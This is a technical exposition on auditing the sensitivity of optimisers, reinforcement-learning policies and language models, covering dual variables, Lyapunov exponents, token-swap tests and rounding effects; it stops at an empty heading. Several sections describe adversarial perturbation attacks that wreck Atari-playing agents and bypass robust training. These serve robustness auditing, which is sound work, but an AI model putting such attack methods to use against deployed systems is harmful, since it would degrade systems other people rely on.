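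The norm in the denominator depends on how the auditor limits the changes. For a Euclidean limit, the auditor uses the Euclidean length of the sensitivity vector. For a separate limit on each change, the auditor uses the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, or of only the relevant entries if changes can go only one way. In the two-region system, the two failures are 15 and 23.7 degrees away under a Euclidean limit, and 15 and 18.75 degrees away under separate limits. Kazi and Sundar point out that a 5% rise at each of 100 locations has a Euclidean length of 0.5, so a Euclidean margin of 0.5 does not mean that total demand can grow by 50%.

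Maximising the margin by choosing how generators share the response is a convex problem if the voltage controls are fixed, but becomes nonconvex if they must be chosen too. An auditor can therefore compute the margin of an existing controller quite easily, even if designing the best controller is hard.

Certificates can also cover a range of operating conditions. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (Sambharya, Anand and Pappas, 2026) searches a set of starting states for one in which a controller's planning problem has no solution. The search varies the state and the Farkas weights together to maximise the amount by which the constraints conflict, capped at 1. Since any certificate can be scaled up to the cap, the maximum is 0 if every state has a plan and 1 if at least one does not.

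The test case was a controller for the water levels in two connected tanks. Without a constraint on where the plan had to end, the planning problem was always feasible. Engineers often require each plan to end exactly at the target level to keep later planning problems feasible. Here, that requirement made the first problem infeasible for some states when the pumps' range was narrow or the planning horizon was short. The method relies on the controller approximating the tanks by linear equations at each step, because Farkas' lemma doesn't apply to nonconvex constraints.

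### Planned prices and real harm

The dual variables of a scheduling problem measure changes in planned cost, which can have the opposite sign from changes in true cost. In the earlier two-region example, a reading one degree too low in region 2 cuts the planned cost by $100 but raises the true cost by $900 if the local plant can't increase its output within the hour.

The auditor can get the $900 from a second optimisation problem that uses the real demand, fixes whatever the operator can no longer change, and allows unserved demand at a price of $1,000. The dual variable of the local plant's scheduled output is then $1,000 − $100 = $900. This gives the cost of a change in that schedule, but the size of the change x2 causes depends on the forecaster and scheduler.

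Infeasibility has the same weakness when used as a measure of harm. At x2 = 17 the scheduler finds no plan, although real demand is still 55 MW and the grid can easily meet it. The harm depends on what the software does next, such as reusing yesterday's schedule or calling an operator. A feasible plan can also lead the system to break its limits. Sambharya and colleagues point out that a controller's predicted next state satisfies the limits by construction, but the true next state may not if the controller's linear approximation is inaccurate, so they check the true next state separately. In the two-tank system, it stayed within the limits in every setting where the planning problem was always feasible.

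### On-off decisions

Dual variables can also miss the cost of switching something on. Suppose region 2's plant costs $500 to start. At x2 = −5, the line meets all of region 2's demand and the planned cost is $1,800. At x2 = −4.9, the scheduler has to start the plant to produce 0.1 MW, and the planned cost jumps to $2,310. If the auditor fixes the on-off decision and calculates prices for the rest of the problem, the price is $20 on one side of x2 = −5 and $100 on the other, and neither includes the $500 start-up cost.

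When the disturbances are on-off events, such as the loss of a power line, there is no gradient to follow. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) searches for the combination of line failures that forces an operator to cut off the most demand. With 15 candidate lines and five failures, there are 3,003 combinations. At about 24 seconds each, checking them all takes roughly 20 hours for one pattern of demand.

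Cho and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the least demand the operator would have to cut for each combination. They then used the network and a simplified version of the grid's physics to search for the worst combinations. Since the network can rank combinations wrongly, they re-solved the full operating problem for up to ten of the top candidates. On grids with 14 and 118 buses, the method took less than a minute, and its results were on average 5.8% from the benchmark. An auditor could use the same approach for a scheduler with many on-off decisions, but it can't guarantee that no worse combination exists.

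### Tracing fragile decisions to training data

If a model predicts the costs in a linear program, the dual variables also show how close the optimiser is to choosing a different plan. The reduced cost of an unused option is its cost minus the value, at current shadow prices, of what it would replace. The option becomes worth using when its reduced cost falls below zero. In the earlier choice between supplier A at $50 and supplier B at $53, the reduced cost of B is $3. The smallest change in the two predicted prices that closes this gap is a $1.50 increase for A and a $1.50 decrease for B, which has a Euclidean length of $2.12.

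Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, use this distance to find training examples that make decisions fragile. Let v be the change in the plan when one unit of option k is added. The reduced cost of k is then vᵀy, where y is the vector of predicted costs, and the distance to the switch is vᵀy/|v|. An influence function estimates how the model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. The chain rule then gives the resulting change in the predicted costs and in vᵀy. A positive result means the example moves the prediction further from a switch.

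The method also needs a small set of reliable data to show which decisions are correct. It gives more weight to training examples that stabilise correct decisions or destabilise wrong ones, then retrains the model. In a test on shortest paths across a small grid, random noise corrupted 20% of the 400 training examples and raised average regret from 0.851 to 1.003. Reweighting lowered it to 0.944, reversing 39% of the increase, compared with about 30% for the next best method.

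The gain was much smaller on random linear programs, where reweighting recovered about 15% of the damage. With a small neural network as the predictor, one round of reweighting helped, but five rounds gave worse results than none. Zhang, Amin and Perakis suggest that errors in the influence estimates build up over the rounds. Their theory assumes that the linear programs aren't degenerate, and they leave integer programs to future work. The experiments measure recovery from noisy training data, so they don't show whether the retrained models resist deliberate changes to their inputs.

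### Duals of learning constraints

Dual variables can also show which inputs make a requirement hard for a model to meet during training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can be low even when errors on rare inputs are large. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the error to stay below a limit at practically every input z, and gives each input its own dual variable λ(z). These variables bound how much the best average error could improve if the requirement were loosened at particular inputs, by the same inequality as for the optimiser's constraints.

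The value λ(z) is the sensitivity to the requirement at z divided by the probability of seeing z. A large value marks an input that strongly constrains the model but rarely appears in the data. For example, suppose a model is trained to find a number θ as close as possible to 1, with a loss of (θ − 1)², but θ can't exceed any input x, and x can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The answer is θ = 0, and all the sensitivity lies at x = 0. A finite sample will almost never contain exactly 0, so training on it gives a θ that is slightly too high. An audit based on a finite test set can miss the most important input in the same way.

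Boero and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a programming task. The tasks came from MBPP and, much less often, HumanEval, and the HumanEval examples received larger dual variables. One version capped the dual variables, which is equivalent to letting the model break a requirement for a fixed penalty per unit of violation. Compared with ordinary training, this version was 10.0% more accurate on HumanEval and 0.7% less accurate on MBPP.

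For neural networks, the training problem is nonconvex, so its optimal value can differ from that of the dual problem. Boero and colleagues show that this gap is small if the network is flexible enough to approximate mixtures of the functions it can represent. Even then, λ(z) identifies difficult inputs but not the direction in which a small change would do the most harm. To look for that direction, an auditor could compute the gradient of the final cost at the inputs with the largest λ(z).

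## Policies that act over many steps

Unlike the scheduler in the two-region power system, which plans once, a robot, a driving system or a game-playing agent acts many times, and each action changes its next input. The effect of a small input change can therefore fade within a few steps or grow until the policy fails, and the derivatives of a single decision don't show which will happen.

### How a small deviation grows

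Let s_k be the state of the world at step k, such as a robot's positions and speeds. The policy π chooses the action π(s_k), and the environment T turns the state and the action into the next state:

s_{k+1} = T(s_k, π(s_k)).

By the chain rule, a small deviation δ_k in the state becomes δ_{k+1} = A_kδ_k one step later, where

A_k = ∂T/∂s + (∂T/∂a)(∂π/∂s).

The first term is the effect the deviation would have if the action stayed the same, and the second is the effect of the policy's reaction. A_k is the closed-loop Jacobian. After n steps, the deviation is

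δ_n = A_{n−1} ⋯ A_1A_0δ_0.

Over 20 steps, a deviation grows to about 38 times its original size if each step multiplies it by 1.2, and shrinks to about 1% of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.8.

Suppose a robot is a distance s from its target path, and each action a changes that distance to s + a. One policy chooses a = −0.5s and another chooses a = 0.2s. The first reacts 2.5 times as strongly to its input, but it halves the distance at each step, while the second multiplies it by 1.2. An auditor who looked only at the policies' Jacobians would rank the safe policy as more dangerous.

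With several state variables, a deviation can grow for a while even if it later vanishes. Suppose each step multiplies a position error and a speed error by 0.9, and also adds the old speed error to the position error. A speed error of 1 then causes a position error of about 3.9 after ten steps, but only 0.003 after 100. The auditor therefore has to choose a time horizon of n steps and find the top singular vector of the n-step product. Power iteration works as before, but each iteration now covers a whole simulated episode.

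*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) summarises this product by its finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is 1/n times the logarithm of the product's largest singular value, where n is the number of steps. If the gain is 1.2 at every step, the exponent is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. If the exponent is at most μ throughout a convex region, two paths that start there end at most e^(μn) times as far apart as they began. With a gain of 1.2, two paths must start within about 0.26 mm of each other to stay less than 1 cm apart after 20 steps.

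A large exponent doesn't always indicate a fault. Two paths that pass an obstacle on opposite sides separate quickly, so Nasir and Zenati interpret high values around obstacles as evidence that the policy avoids them. An auditor should check where the separating paths lead before calling a large exponent dangerous.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained policies

The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ is the average growth rate of an extremely small deviation over a very long time:

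λ = lim (1/t) ln(|δ_t| / |δ_0|).

Nearby paths converge if λ is negative. If it is positive, the distance between them grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/λ steps until it is no longer small. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state. If the largest is positive but the sum is negative, the system is chaotic, meaning nearby paths separate but stay within a bounded region.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They tested three learning algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. From each starting state, they followed a set of tiny deviations for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, they rescaled the deviations and made them perpendicular again to keep them from all turning toward the fastest-growing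 direction.

With no actions, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task. With any of the trained policies, it was positive in all four tasks that involved a walking or running body, which means the policies had made these systems chaotic. In one case, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps.

A policy can perform well even when its movement is chaotic. The algorithm Dreamer V3, for example, had an exponent of 0.17 on a standing task but earned 973 of a possible 1,000 points. Young and Pugeault also calculated exponents for the reward, which were positive on the same four tasks. But a positive reward exponent only means that tiny differences in reward grow at first. It doesn't measure how large they become.

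The likely cause is that the reward doesn't constrain every part of the movement. A walking reward may depend only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so it doesn't train the policy to correct deviations in the limbs. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) therefore retrained each finished policy to follow its own best recorded run in every observed dimension. They used two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO.

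| Policy and task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, humanoid walking | 0.192 | 0.003 | 920 | 940 |
| SAC, humanoid running | 0.206 | 0.004 | 282 | 346 |
| PPO, two-legged walker walking | 0.046 | 0.053 | 961 | 904 |
| PPO, humanoid walking | 0.012 | 0.005 | 28 | 4 |

An exponent of 0.192 corresponds to a gain of 1.21 per step, so the invented gain of 1.2 is realistic. For SAC, retraining removed nearly all of this growth without lowering the reward on the humanoid tasks. The results for PPO are much weaker. Its humanoid policy had a low exponent from the start, probably because it had never learned to walk and a robot lying on the floor is very stable. An auditor should therefore always check the reward when interpreting an exponent.

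A positive exponent λ also limits how far ahead gradients are useful. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. The effect of a starting deviation on that reward can grow like e^(λt), so the sum of discounted effects stays finite only if λ is below −ln γ. For γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.01, and SAC's original humanoid policies had exponents about 20 times that. For such systems, the auditor should simulate whole episodes with changes of realistic size, or use gradients only over short horizons.

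### Growth in robot arms

The exponential formula assumes that the deviation stays small and the growth rate stays steady. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. Many robot policies plan a chunk of several actions and execute all of them before using new sensor data. Goyal added a small error to one action and measured how far the robot drifted from its undisturbed path, both with the remaining actions fixed and with the policy replanning at every step.

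Goyal called a state unstable if the deviation clearly grew fast enough to at least double over the measurement window. On a lifting task with fixed actions, 70% of the demonstration states were unstable over eight steps, but 21% over 24 steps. For GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, the figures on a cabinet-opening task were 82% and 7%. Deviations mostly grew in the first few steps and then levelled off, so an auditor who extrapolated from the early growth would greatly overstate the later growth.

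This is a reason to be cautious about one-step rankings such as the one in *DRAP* (2026), a training method that gives more weight to states where a small deviation grows most in the next step.

Replanning did not reliably correct the errors either. It often stopped the clear growth, but deviations clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task. These policies had learned by imitating successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovery from a mistake. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of imitation methods, the learned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the system and the expert controller are both stable.

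The robot's low-level controller also belongs in the closed-loop Jacobian. *Tune to Learn* (2026) shows that soft, heavily damped controllers absorb a policy's action errors, and reports that this is why policies with higher training error often performed better once deployed.

### Sensor errors that persist

A badly calibrated sensor adds the same error v at every step. If B_k is the effect of a sensor error on the next state, the deviation follows

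δ_{k+1} = A_kδ_k + B_kv.

Suppose the robot in the earlier example chooses a = −g(s + v), where g is the strength of its reaction. The first step moves it by only −gv, but for any g between 0 and 2 it eventually settles at s = −v, where the sensor reads zero. A weak reaction therefore delays the error without reducing its final size. With g = 0.1, the robot has made 10% of the full error after one step and 88% after 20.

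Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations. Adding random noise to the objects' recorded positions during training taught the policies to rely less on those readings and more on the position of the robot's hand. In the demonstrations, the hand's position is a good clue to where the object is, because people steer the hand toward it. After deployment, the policy steers the hand, so the hand's position reflects the policy's earlier errors.

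Malili measured how sensitive each policy was to the object's position in a single step, relative to a policy trained without noise. In all 24 policies trained with noise, a constant error in the position reading shifted the robot's aim by more than expected from this sensitivity. Of the 15 that passed the study's quality checks, 8 shifted their aim by almost the full error.

The less sensitive policies also failed more often when the readings were perfect. These are the results for diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, on a task of picking up a can:

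| Training noise | One-step sensitivity | Success with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

The policy that looked most robust in a one-step test was the least reliable in use. Malili predicted the 9 mm and 18 mm success rates from the measured sensitivity before running those policies, and both predictions were within three percentage points of the actual rates. But the amount of training noise predicts success equally well, so low sensitivity may not be the cause. Sensitivity was also only weakly related to success for a simpler type of neural network, and each setting had only two training runs. The results still show that an auditor can't treat a small one-step Jacobian as proof of robustness.

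### When a changed action does harm

A change in an image classifier's answer is usually a mistake because each image has a correct label, but a policy often has several good actions, and switching between them may not lower its reward. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, therefore defines sensitivity by the total reward R of an episode. A vector v is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some small ε, adding εv to every observation greatly lowers the expected R, while adding a random vector of the same length leaves it about the same.

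A simple policy shows how one direction can cause harm in many states. Suppose the policy gives each action a the score w_aᵀs in state s and takes the action with the highest score. Moving s along w_b raises the score of action b more than the others, provided the weight vectors aren't too similar. If b is a bad action in many important states, the same small shift does harm in all of them.

Korkmaz tested this on agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Korkmaz used an attack to find a small change that altered the agent's action in one randomly chosen frame, then added that change to every frame of a new episode. The table shows the loss of score on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (a drop to the score an agent would get by always choosing the worst action).

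| Game | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game | Random noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In JamesBond, this fixed change did far more harm than computing a new change for each frame, which scored only 0.10. The fixed change kept pushing the agent toward one action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The frame-by-frame changes altered its actions in different ways, with little effect on the outcome. An audit that counts changed actions can therefore miss the most harmful direction.

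The transfer between games is less general than it appears from the table, because these directions came from an attack that favours sparse changes. Directions from the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred well to Pong and RoadRunner but did no more harm than random noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

### The RA-NLD algorithm

A direction computed from one frame depends on which frame the auditor happens to choose. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a method called RA-NLD that combines all the states a policy visits. The agents in question estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and choose the action a* with the highest value. The method has five steps:

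1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. In each state, convert the values into probabilities π(s, a) proportional to e^Q(s, a).
3. Hold a* fixed and compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy, −log π(s, a*), with respect to the input.
4. Average ggᵀ over the states to get a matrix L.
5. Take the top eigenvector G of L.

L is the gradient second-moment matrix with the cross-entropy as the outcome, so G is the policy's most sensitive direction on average.

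To compare a reference set of states S with another set S′, Korkmaz calculates the quotient

Λ(S′, S) = (G′ᵀLG′) / (GᵀLG),

where L and G come from S and G′ comes from S′. This is the share of the greatest possible average sensitivity on S that the other set's direction achieves, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the power system with mixed congested and uncongested hours, the greatest value was 8,088. If another set of hours gave the direction (1, 0), the quotient would be 3,600/8,088, or 0.45.

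Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari episodes with a second set of ordinary episodes and with episodes under four attacks. The table includes two of the attacks.

| Game | Second ordinary set | Carlini–Wagner attack | Nesterov momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

In Pong, the quotient falls from 0.49 to 0.04 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The direction to which the policy is most sensitive during the attack has almost no effect in ordinary play, so a map made from ordinary episodes would miss that direction. But even without an attack, the direction found in one set of Pong episodes achieved only half of the greatest possible sensitivity on another set. An auditor should first compare separate sets of ordinary episodes in this way, because a low quotient may only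 mean that the direction varies from run to run.

RA-NLD has a more basic weakness as a measure of harm. With two actions, the gradient g is proportional to the probability of the action not chosen. A state where the two actions have equal values therefore counts about 5,600 times as much in L as one where the values differ by 5, if the gap between the values is equally sensitive to the input in both states. But when the values are equal, the two actions are equally good by the agent's own estimate. The method thus gives the most weight to the decisions that are easiest to change, and these may matter least.

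The 2024 study doesn't test whether adding G to the observations lowers the score, so it doesn't establish that G is a high-sensitivity direction in the 2022 sense. An auditor could test this by adding G to every frame, and separately subtracting it, then comparing the total reward in each case with the total reward under random patterns of the same size.

### Robustly trained policies

Several training methods are meant to make an agent's actions robust to small input changes. The best known is SA-DQN, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It penalises the agent if a change within a fixed limit per pixel could make another action look better than the chosen one. It can also certify, for some states, that no such change alters the action. According to the paper, certifying the total reward is impossible for most tasks.

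Korkmaz's 2024 study reports that this training moves the sensitive directions instead of removing them. In the robustly trained agents, G was concentrated on different parts of the screen than in ordinary agents. The gradient's size also varied more from state to state in RoadRunner and Freeway. The plots of this variation use standardised gradients, so they show larger relative changes but don't show that the agents were more sensitive overall.

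The 2022 study provides more direct evidence of harm. Changing the inputs of robustly trained agents along directions computed from ordinary agents caused 40% of the possible loss in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and all of it in Pong. Random noise caused 6% or less. These results don't contradict the certificates, because the study limited the total Euclidean length of the change, not the change to each pixel.

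Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested natural image changes such as blur, small rotations and different brightness. These changes lowered ordinary agents' scores about as much as a Carlini–Wagner attack and required no access to the model. When Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes, robustly trained agents generally did worse than ordinary ones. Over one range of brightness, the robustly trained agents failed almost completely while the ordinary agent was barely affected.

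A second comparison, at fixed strengths, is less clear because nearly every agent failed, which left little room for differences to show. The main exception was blur in BankHeist, where the robustly trained SA-DQN agent lost almost nothing while the ordinary agent lost 98% of the possible score. Robust training can therefore make a policy weaker against some natural changes and much stronger against others.

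Other researchers have confirmed that robust training works against the changes it was designed for. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that in one game, projected gradient descent cut an ordinary agent's score from 41,492 to 0, but cut a robustly trained SA-DQN agent's score only from 46,372 to 44,960. The certificates covered 82% of the SA-DQN agent's actions.

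The evidence for RA-NLD, for directions shared between games and for the weakness against natural changes comes from a single author, and no other team appears to have replicated it. All of it comes from Atari games, and most of it concerns one family of learning algorithms. The results may not extend to other algorithms. In the tests in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), small attacks that ruined ordinary agents from that family did little harm to ordinary agents trained with A3C. The comparison between ordinary and robust training also depends on the set-up. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes that the original SA-DQN agents used a single video frame as input, whereas Atari agents usually receive four.

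## Language models: embeddings, wording and concepts

A language model also acts step by step, because each word it generates becomes part of its next input. But its input is text, which can't change by an arbitrarily small amount the way a thermometer reading can. For example, no word lies a hundredth of the way from "paid" to "late". An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as a small change before using derivatives on a language model.

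### Why a gradient may point at no word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The model's layers turn the embeddings into hidden states. A matrix called the unembedding turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If a lender asks the model to label an applicant "Good" or "Bad", the decision rule may compare the probabilities of those two tokens.

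Automatic differentiation gives the gradient g of an outcome, such as the probability of "Bad", with respect to the embedding of any token in the prompt. To first order, replacing token a with token b changes the outcome by gᵀ(e_b − e_a), where e_a and e_b are their embeddings.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the gradient at one word were (3, 4). The most sensitive direction would be (0.6, 0.8), and a step of length 1 along it would raise the outcome by an estimated 5. But if the only available replacement words differ from the current word by (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), the estimated changes are 3, 1 and −4. None of these words lies in the most sensitive direction, and the largest estimated increase is 3. Even that estimate is doubtful, because the gradient is reliable only for small changes and replacing a word is not a small change.

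The same reasoning applies to whole prompts. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares two prompts with the same meaning. It writes the gap between their log-probabilities for a token as a gradient times the difference in hidden states, plus a remainder that grows with the square of that difference. Prompts with the same meaning can still have very different hidden states, and the remainder may then matter more than the gradient term.

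An auditor can respond by measuring sensitivity at three levels:

- embeddings, which can change by any amount but may not match any text
- wording, where every change is real text but no change is very small
- concepts, such as gender, which the auditor can vary as directions in the model's hidden states

### Embeddings and rounding error

Embeddings allow small steps in principle, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined the consequences in Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They moved a prompt's embedding x by a step ε along a direction v and computed

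|f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε,

where f gives the last hidden state. In exact arithmetic, this ratio approaches the singular value when v is a singular vector and ε shrinks to zero.

At a step of 0.1, Llama's responses broadly followed the order of the singular values. But at a step of 10⁻¹⁰, Llama seemed about equally sensitive to the top singular vector, the bottom one, single coordinates and a random direction.

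Rounding explains this. A 32-bit number near 0.01 can change only in jumps of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ does not change it, while an entry much closer to zero does change. The step that reaches the model therefore no longer points along v. Later layers round again and can amplify the differences. In one set of tests on Llama, the last hidden state drifted by about 0.0001. Dividing that drift by 10⁻¹⁰ gives an apparent sensitivity of a million, although the largest singular value for the prompt "The capital of France is" was 615.

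Islam and colleagues distinguish three ranges of step size. Very small steps are rounded away and leave the output unchanged. Somewhat larger steps cause erratic changes, mostly from rounding error, and only steps well above that range show the model's real response. The largest step that left the hidden state unchanged averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ across all 4,096 singular vectors, even though the singular values ran from almost zero to 615. Using 16-bit numbers moved the ranges to larger steps and 64-bit numbers moved them to smaller ones, but neither removed them.

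Rounding can change the model's answer when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and varied the embedding over three two-dimensional grids with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring grid cells gave different answers, and each grid contained roughly 800 separate regions. The results were similar when one axis was the singular vector with the smallest singular value.

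Ordinary prompts are less sensitive to tiny changes. In the tests without a constructed tie, the gap between the two highest logits averaged 0.5 to 1.0 and barely moved. But a long answer contains hundreds of token choices, and a single near tie can change all the text after it. Different hardware can also add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

An auditor with white-box access can avoid the worst of this by using automatic differentiation, which doesn't divide by a step size. If only finite differences are available, averaging helps. In one test, the true largest singular value was 615, but a single estimate was above 900. Averaging ten runs with a little added noise gave about 600, and averaging 100 gave a value close to the true one. The auditor should also test steps of several sizes and discard any ranking that appears only at the smallest ones.

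### Which directions change the answer

If a few directions accounted for most of a language model's sensitivity, an auditor could inspect them one by one. The evidence partly supports this premise. For the prompt about France, the 50th singular value was 31, about a twentieth of the first.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports even stronger concentration in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but for a different matrix, a "detached" Jacobian that treats the nonlinear parts of each layer as constants. Multiplying this matrix by the input embeddings reproduces the model's output almost exactly, and only a few of its singular values are large. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most" and to words about bridges and local geography.

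The detached Jacobian doesn't measure sensitivity, though. Many models use the function x × sigmoid(x), which equals 0.731 at x = 1. Freezing the sigmoid there gives a slope of 0.731. Multiplying that slope by x reproduces the output exactly, but the true derivative is 0.928. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The true derivative predicts a rise of 0.093, while the frozen slope predicts 0.073. Golden notes that the reconstruction holds only at the given input. An auditor can use the detached Jacobian to see how a prediction is put together, but needs the ordinary Jacobian to see how it would change.

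Directions with small singular values can also matter more than those values suggest. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the last hidden state of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

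This is because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any one prediction. Suppose that after "She poured the milk into the", "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, and a change raises one logit by ε and lowers the other by ε. The logits move a squared distance of 2ε², and the prediction changes by ε²/2, as measured by the Fisher form introduced for probability outputs. The same shift between two very unlikely words moves the logits just as far but has almost no effect on the prediction. Singular values weight all tokens equally, so they are small along any direction that separates only a few tokens. Xu found that the leading candidates differed unusually strongly along these directions.

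The effect varied widely between documents. Relative to how far the logits moved, the low-ranked directions changed the prediction more than random ones in 83% to 93% of documents. Their total effect was larger in only 47% to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra prediction loss. Xu studied only the last hidden state, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. As with the hidden layers of image classifiers, an auditor should take the derivative of the quantity that the decision depends on, such as the gap between the logits of "Good" and "Bad".

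The result of a comparison with random directions also depends on how the researcher draws those directions. Sparse autoencoders break a model's hidden states down into simpler features, with some error. These errors had seemed to disturb predictions far more than they should, but *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that the anomaly disappeared with a better choice of comparison directions.

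A related measure tries to express the stability of a prediction as a single distance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, divide an allowed change in the output probabilities by the overall size of the Jacobian J of those probabilities with respect to the last hidden state. They show that

|J|² = Σ oᵢ² |wᵢ − μ|²,

where oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its row in the unembedding, and μ is the average of the rows weighted by probability. To first order, any smaller change in the hidden state keeps the probabilities within the allowed limit.

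This distance can be large even when the answer is fragile. If N tokens are equally likely and their rows all lie at distance r from μ, then |J| is r/√N, so the safe distance for a tie between 100 tokens is about seven times that for a tie between two. In both cases, a tiny change can alter which token ranks first. Liu and colleagues report correlations consistent with this. Across 309 varied prompts, the distance rose with the number of plausible tokens (a correlation of 0.95) and fell as the margin between the top two grew (−0.40). It rose with the margin only among confident predictions (0.62). An auditor should therefore report the margin as well.

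In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use near ties to detect whether a provider has changed its model. They look for prompts with more than one top token, which they call border inputs. The method requires only the output tokens, and an auditor could use it to check whether a vendor's model is still the one they audited.

### Swapping one word at a time

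Many auditors can't see a model's embeddings or gradients. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose a method for this case in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. Ideally, they would measure a token's sensitivity as the change in the model's answers per unit change in the token, as the change in the token shrinks to zero. Text has no such limit, so they use the smallest real change, which is to swap the token for one of its nearest tokens according to a separate embedding model.

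Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so comparing one answer before the swap with one after it reveals little. Suppose a model approves a loan application in 90% of runs. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree 18% of the time. Rauba and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of answers:

1. Collect many answers to the original prompt.
2. Swap one token for a near neighbour and collect many answers to the new prompt.
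3. Convert every answer into an embedding, so that two answers with the same meaning count as similar even if the words differ.
4. Compute how far apart the two sets are, and test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.
5. Repeat for several neighbours and average the results for each token.

The fourth step uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each of the two sets. Suppose two answers have distance 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. If a swap lowers the approval rate from 90% to 60%, the energy distance is 2 × 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18. It would be zero if the swap had no effect.

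Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt by importance for seven models and found that the rankings differed greatly. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. An auditor therefore can't reuse one model's ranking for another. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, however, and comparing two separate runs on the same model would show how much.

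Averaging p-values over neighbours can hide a dangerous swap. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the swap had no effect. If one neighbour has a p-value of 0.001 and four others have p-values of 0.5, the average is 0.4, and the word looks harmless. An auditor looking for the worst case should also report the most harmful neighbour, with its p-value corrected for the number of swaps tested.

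The number of queries is another limit. A prompt of 100 tokens, with five neighbours for each token and 20 answers for each neighbour, takes 10,000 queries. The method also changes one token at a time, so it can miss words that matter only in combination. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of test to any change in the prompt, including a rewritten paragraph, but the auditor still has to decide which changes to try.

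### Rewriting the whole prompt

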